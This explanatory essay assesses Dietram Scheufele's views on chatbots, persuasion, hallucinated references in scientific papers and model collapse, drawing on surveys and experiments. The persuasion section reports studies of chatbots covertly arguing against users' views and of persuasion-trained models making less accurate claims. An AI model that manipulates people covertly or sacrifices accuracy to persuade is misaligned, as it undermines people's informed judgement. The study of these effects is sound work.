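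Shao thinks existing remedies such as fact-checking often assume an intentional communicator. That seems doubtful, since a fact-checker can compare a claim with the evidence without knowing why anyone made it. Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle to checking what chatbots say, because fact-checkers can find a false public post, but a false answer in a private chat may be seen by only one person.

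### Who asks chatbots about science, and whom do they convince?

In online surveys of adults in seven countries, including the United States, Germany and South Korea, the share who used ChatGPT to look for science information rose from 9% in 2023 to 19% in 2024. Most of the increase came from growth in the number of ChatGPT users overall. Shao cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in which 46% of Americans said they used AI tools to look for information of any kind. A 2024 poll by KFF, an American health policy organization, found that 17% of US adults asked chatbots for health information or advice at least once a month. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. These figures measure different things and can't be combined into one trend, but using chatbots to look for information is clearly common.

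Trust in generative AI is moderate. In the 2024 seven-country survey, people who used ChatGPT for science gave generative AI average trust scores ranging from 3.2 out of 5 in Denmark to 4.0 in Taiwan. Overall, their scores were about half a point higher than those of people who didn't use ChatGPT. The KFF poll found that most Americans were not confident that chatbots gave accurate health information.

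People who asked ChatGPT about science also came across science news more often than people who didn't use it. So in 2024, chatbots were mainly an extra source for people who already heard about science, and did little to reach the audiences Scheufele worries about most. That may have changed since companies built AI answers into ordinary search, where people see them without choosing to use a chatbot.

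Information can reach people without convincing them. For *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) asked US adults to use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, then analyzed the conversations and the participants' credibility ratings. The ratings depended most on differences between participants. People who accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger tended to find the material more credible. After accounting for these differences, Wang found that positive wording and richer content were associated with higher credibility.

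This fits Scheufele's view that people judge information by what they already believe. It is also consistent with the success of the conspiracy dialogues, because a person can rate a chatbot as less credible than others do and still move a little toward its position. Wang's results on wording are also correlations, and ChatGPT may have worded its answers differently because people asked it different questions.

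### Does tailoring make AI more manipulative?

In his July 2026 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, Scheufele says that "bespoke, tailored AI" can adapt its wording to each person's preferences in real time. He accepts that this could be useful in emergencies. But he says that commercial or political use would take an already serious problem of manipulation "to 15 on a 10-point scale".

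Scheufele is right to take AI persuasion seriously. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But their finding doesn't show that AI's persuasiveness comes from tailoring.

Experiments that isolate the effect of tailoring have mostly found it to be small. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes an experiment with 8,587 people in which GPT-4 was given personal and political details about some participants but not others. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and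 colleagues, 2025), which describes an experiment with 900 people, reports a result closer to Scheufele's claim. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had basic information about its opponent, but not reliably so without it.

In the largest test, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. Personalizing messages added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when instructed to use particular strategies, such as packing in information. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

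Scheufele may be right about tailoring in a looser sense. A chatbot with no personal data still responds to the objections a person raises, which may partly explain why, in the same study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. These experiments also concerned politics, and none tested a system that had learned about someone over years.

Covert manipulation by chatbots has so far persuaded people less than open argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. The evidence therefore supports concern about chatbots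 that argue openly, at length and with many claims, some of them false, more than concern about systems that secretly find each person's weak spot.

### Is regulation the only remedy?

Scheufele says in the same interview that markets won't fix the problem, because the current business model works too well, and that meaningful regulation is "the only credible path". This is a change of emphasis from 2022, when he and Brossard called for partnerships among scientists, platforms and democratic institutions. Both times he compared users to Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to an IBM computer. He says nobody told Kasparov to learn to play better. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because chess players did learn to play better, largely by training with computers.

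The break-glass episode is better evidence for his view. Facebook reduced the amount of untrustworthy news people saw for a few months, then reversed the change. A company can undo an improvement like this unless a law or something else prevents it.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, but the ban has to be enforced, and platforms' response to the Digital Services Act is not encouraging. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025), in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, argue that platforms have strong incentives to comply with data-access rules only in part or not at all. They recommend also pressuring companies through public opinion, the news media and political groups, backed by strong oversight.

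The persuasion experiments also suggest that limits on the use of personal data would probably reduce persuasion only slightly, though they may be worthwhile for privacy. Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are trying to persuade might not help much either, since the chatbot that argued openly was the one that changed people's minds. Testing models for accuracy when someone instructs them to persuade would address the problem more directly, and developers could start doing that without waiting for a law.

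Some improvements may not cost platforms much. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports an experiment in which people in France and Germany followed news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. Afterwards, they knew more about current affairs and were better at telling true stories from false ones. The article also cites evidence that recommending more news on YouTube did not make people use the site less. If that holds for other platforms, and for science as well as news, platforms' business model is less of an obstacle than Scheufele thinks. But the experiment's participants, like those in the conspiracy dialogues, had agreed to take part.

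## Could the use of AI in research weaken trust in science?

Chatbots can mislead people about sound research, but Scheufele has also come to worry about the research itself. In August 2025 he gave a lecture at the University of Utah titled "Science and Communication in an Age of 'Synthetic Reality'". The abstract, in the university's *Distinguished Visitor Dietram Scheufele Brings Expertise on Public Perception of AI* (2025), describes AI's "incredible promise" for automating and accelerating discovery and mentions companies such as Google, which combine people's digital traces with biological measurements to explore genetics and public health. His main complaint was again that companies hold data academics can't get, and he wanted the AI industry to work with researchers in good faith.

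In his July 2026 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, Scheufele said that researchers who adopt AI publish more and collect more citations, while research as a whole gets narrower. Peer reviewers miss hallucinations, he said, and the papers containing them become training data for the next language models, so errors "compound with each iteration". The public is still expected to trust the resulting research. He made much the same argument that summer with Isabelle Freiling and a third co-author, in a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery* that called the effects "an existential threat to science itself".

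### Do scientists who use AI publish more and explore less?

Scheufele said that early adopters of AI are three times as likely as others to be published, and five times as likely to be cited. He named no source, but the numbers closely match those Hao, Xu and colleagues reported in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Its classifications of a sample agreed fairly well with those of human experts.

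Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. These are differences in the number of papers and citations, so they don't mean that AI users were three times as likely to be published. They also compare users with non-users, not early adopters with everyone else.

Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their estimates have also changed a lot since the first version of the paper, in which they put the advantage at 67% more papers and 3.16 times the citations (Hao and colleagues, 2024).

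To measure narrowing, they placed every paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar topics lie close together. For a batch of papers at points pᵢ, with their average position at c, the "knowledge extent" is

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

or the distance from the center to the farthest paper. The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. That is a modest difference, and each batch's score depends on a single outlying paper. Since fewer than 1% of the papers used AI, it also doesn't mean that science as a whole has shrunk by 4.63%.

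Scheufele's remark that AI research happens in "silos" has some support. Hao and colleagues found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Scheufele also said that much of this research does not build on previous science, but Hao and colleagues did not find that. The work that follows from an AI paper covers a slightly wider range of topics than the work that follows from other papers. Hao and colleagues suspect that research has narrowed because scientists use AI where data are plentiful and neglect questions where data are scarce.

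The AI in this study is mainly older machine learning, such as image-classification software, rather than generative AI, which is a bigger problem for Scheufele's chain. The study's analysis of language models is preliminary, though it points the same way. A biologist who uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning system, to predict a protein's shape does not risk getting an invented reference from it. So the scientists who gained citations in this study are mostly not the ones whose papers contain chatbot hallucinations.

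### How many papers contain made-up references?

Scheufele said that hallucinations had turned up in conference proceedings from institutions "such as Cambridge and Harvard". He was probably thinking of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that no single university runs. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues checked 4,841 of its papers on behalf of GPTZero, a company that makes tools for detecting AI text and false citations. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* reports 100 confirmed hallucinated references in just over 50 papers, about 1.1% of those checked. One reference credited a real article to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". The team sorted the results by the authors' institutions, which may explain Scheufele's wording. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* mentions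 top American universities and Google.

The false references do not necessarily mean that the papers' findings are false, as the NeurIPS board told *Fortune* (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). An author may have given a chatbot a partial description of a real paper and asked it only to format the reference.

Other researchers have looked beyond NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined three conferences on language processing, and *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) covered four on machine learning and computer security. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), written for *Nature*, sampled five large publishers across all subjects. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026)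 describes an audit, published in the *Lancet*, of biomedical papers.

| Audit | Papers checked | Share with made-up references |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | About 1.1% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from 2024 and 2025 | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at four conferences | About 5% of 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had at least two |
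| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| *Lancet* audit, reported by CIDRAP | 2.5 million biomedical papers | 1 in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 277 in early 2026 |

The shares are hard to compare because the definitions differ. Russinovich and colleagues also counted real papers with badly wrong author lists, while Naddaf and Quill checked only the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. But both audits that followed the same kind of paper over time found a roughly tenfold rise.

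AI is probably the main cause of the recent rise in references that match no real publication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references to real publications. A few references always fail to match, for instance because of formatting errors, but the share that failed was stable until late 2022 and then rose. They attribute the increase to AI and estimate it at 146,932 references in 2025 across four large collections of papers. The increase was larger in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance.

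They also found that authors who cited nonexistent work had published much less than comparable authors before 2023, but had largely caught up by 2025. Although this is still a correlation, it is better evidence than the *Nature* study for Scheufele's suspicion that the tools that raise output also let errors in, because it concerns language models.

Peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) to their published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Scheufele thinks reviewers probably missed the hallucinations because they used AI too, and some reviewers reportedly do use AI instead of reading the papers. A simpler explanation is that reviewers have never routinely checked references. Systematic reviews cited in the *Lancet* audit found that about one in four references in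 medical journals contained an error. Reviewers are also overloaded, since submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, to 21,575.

Software can do much of this checking cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each. In 2026 ACL, a major language-processing conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after an automated check and human experts found references to nonexistent work. Grounded AI, the company that worked with *Nature*, says its tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers already catch many of them.

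Checking whether a reference exists is easier than checking whether it supports the claim, though. Zhao and colleagues think papers more often cite a real study for something it doesn't say, and software can't yet detect that reliably. Even made-up references can matter a great deal in medicine. In one 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 60% of the 30 references that the *Lancet* auditors could check were made up. A surgeon who relied on that paper would have been following advice with little evidence behind it.

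### Do the errors compound?

Scheufele's claim that errors compound resembles what computer scientists call model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get worse with each generation. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data for round t as a mixture,

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ)D₀ + λₜPₜ,

where D₀ is human data, Pₜ is the current model's output and λₜ is the share of the mixture that comes from the model. Trouble is certain when λₜ is always 1, so that each model learns only from the one before it. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease. A random sample of 1,000 sentences will leave the disease out about 37% of the time. In the simplest version of the theory, a model trained on that sample never mentions the disease, and neither do its successors.

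Developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the human data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarizes experiments in which training each new model on the original data plus everything earlier models had produced prevented collapse in both language models and image generators. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) calculates that in the worst case, where models learn only from each other, the number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Total collapse is therefore "virtually no present threat", although rare information can disappear much sooner.

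Other results are less reassuring. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that adding a small, fixed share of human data does not prevent collapse, but adding enough does. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Some researchers use it to mean that a model deteriorates until it is useless. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, even if it is better than its predecessor.

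Conference papers are also very different from raw model output, because researchers select and edit the text and usually add new results. Zhao and colleagues assert that future models will learn today's hallucinated references, but they didn't test this. The most relevant warning may be in *SynthSentry* (2026), which notes that a language model's fluency and factual accuracy can diverge under repeated training, so a model might become less accurate while remaining just as fluent.

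Errors can also spread without any retraining, and the evidence for this is better. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that don't exist, which are listed only because other papers cite them. A researcher who looks up such a reference, or a chatbot that searches the web, may treat the entry as confirmation that the work exists. Sakai and colleagues warn that some authors may have copied false references from databases or reference managers rather than from a chatbot. Google Scholar can also help expose errors. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited a garbled version of his work. He reported it in January 2026, and the journal corrected the paper in March.

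AI can also produce research that is unusually easy to trust. In 2026 AI systems proved new results in mathematics, and computers checked some of the proofs line by line. Surveys and clinical trials can't be checked this way, so such checking resolves Scheufele's worry for mathematics but not for the kinds of science he studies.

### Has any of this affected trust?

Scheufele, Freiling and their co-author think the most serious consequences may be outside science. In their letter, they write that if research becomes less and less reliable, distrust will no longer be a communication problem, because the public will have good reason for it. They think rules on disclosing AI use and one-year bans for authors who post unchecked AI errors treat only the symptoms. They want scientists to stop putting speed and productivity ahead of a reliable process.

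They also argue that scientists are largely unconcerned, citing a 2025 *Nature* survey in which two-thirds of scientists found it appropriate to draft a paper with AI. But that result doesn't establish a lack of concern, because a scientist can accept AI drafts and still insist on checking every reference.

Surveys so far show no sign that AI has reduced trust in science. The letter notes that science remains among the most trusted institutions in recent Pew data, though trust differs by party. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, then rose slightly to 76% in October 2024. The sharp drop recorded by the General Social Survey came between 2021 and 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared. Made-up references multiplied after that, but most people have probably never heard of them, so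 these figures can't show how trust would change if they did.

In a commentary accompanying the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara called the trend disturbing and mentioned waning public trust as a reason to improve research integrity. Improving integrity is a sensible precaution, but their commentary isn't evidence that fake references reduce trust.

The University of Utah's *AI and Social Media* (2025) announced a talk by Freiling on how people perceive accurate information and misinformation from a scientist, from generative AI, and from a scientist using generative AI. An experiment with this design could separate distrust of AI from distrust of scientists who use it, but the announcement gave no results.

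The closest field evidence is about news. Campante and colleagues (2025), in a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, ran an experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a major German newspaper. They showed some readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers then trusted news less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, but visited the newspaper's website more. Campante and colleagues favor the explanation that a reliable source becomes more valuable when fakes are common, even to people who trust it a little less.

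Science could benefit in the same way if people responded to AI errors by relying more on careful journals or medical bodies. But the newspaper's readers were already familiar with it, and the fakes they worried about came mostly from elsewhere. Made-up references appear in the scientific literature itself, including in some respected journals, and few members of the public read that literature or could say which journals check their references. Scheufele's advice to explain how science tests itself would be easier to follow if more journals checked references. He also leads a $1.5 million project, funded by the John Templeton Foundation, that surveys the public and experts on how people form opinions about AI.
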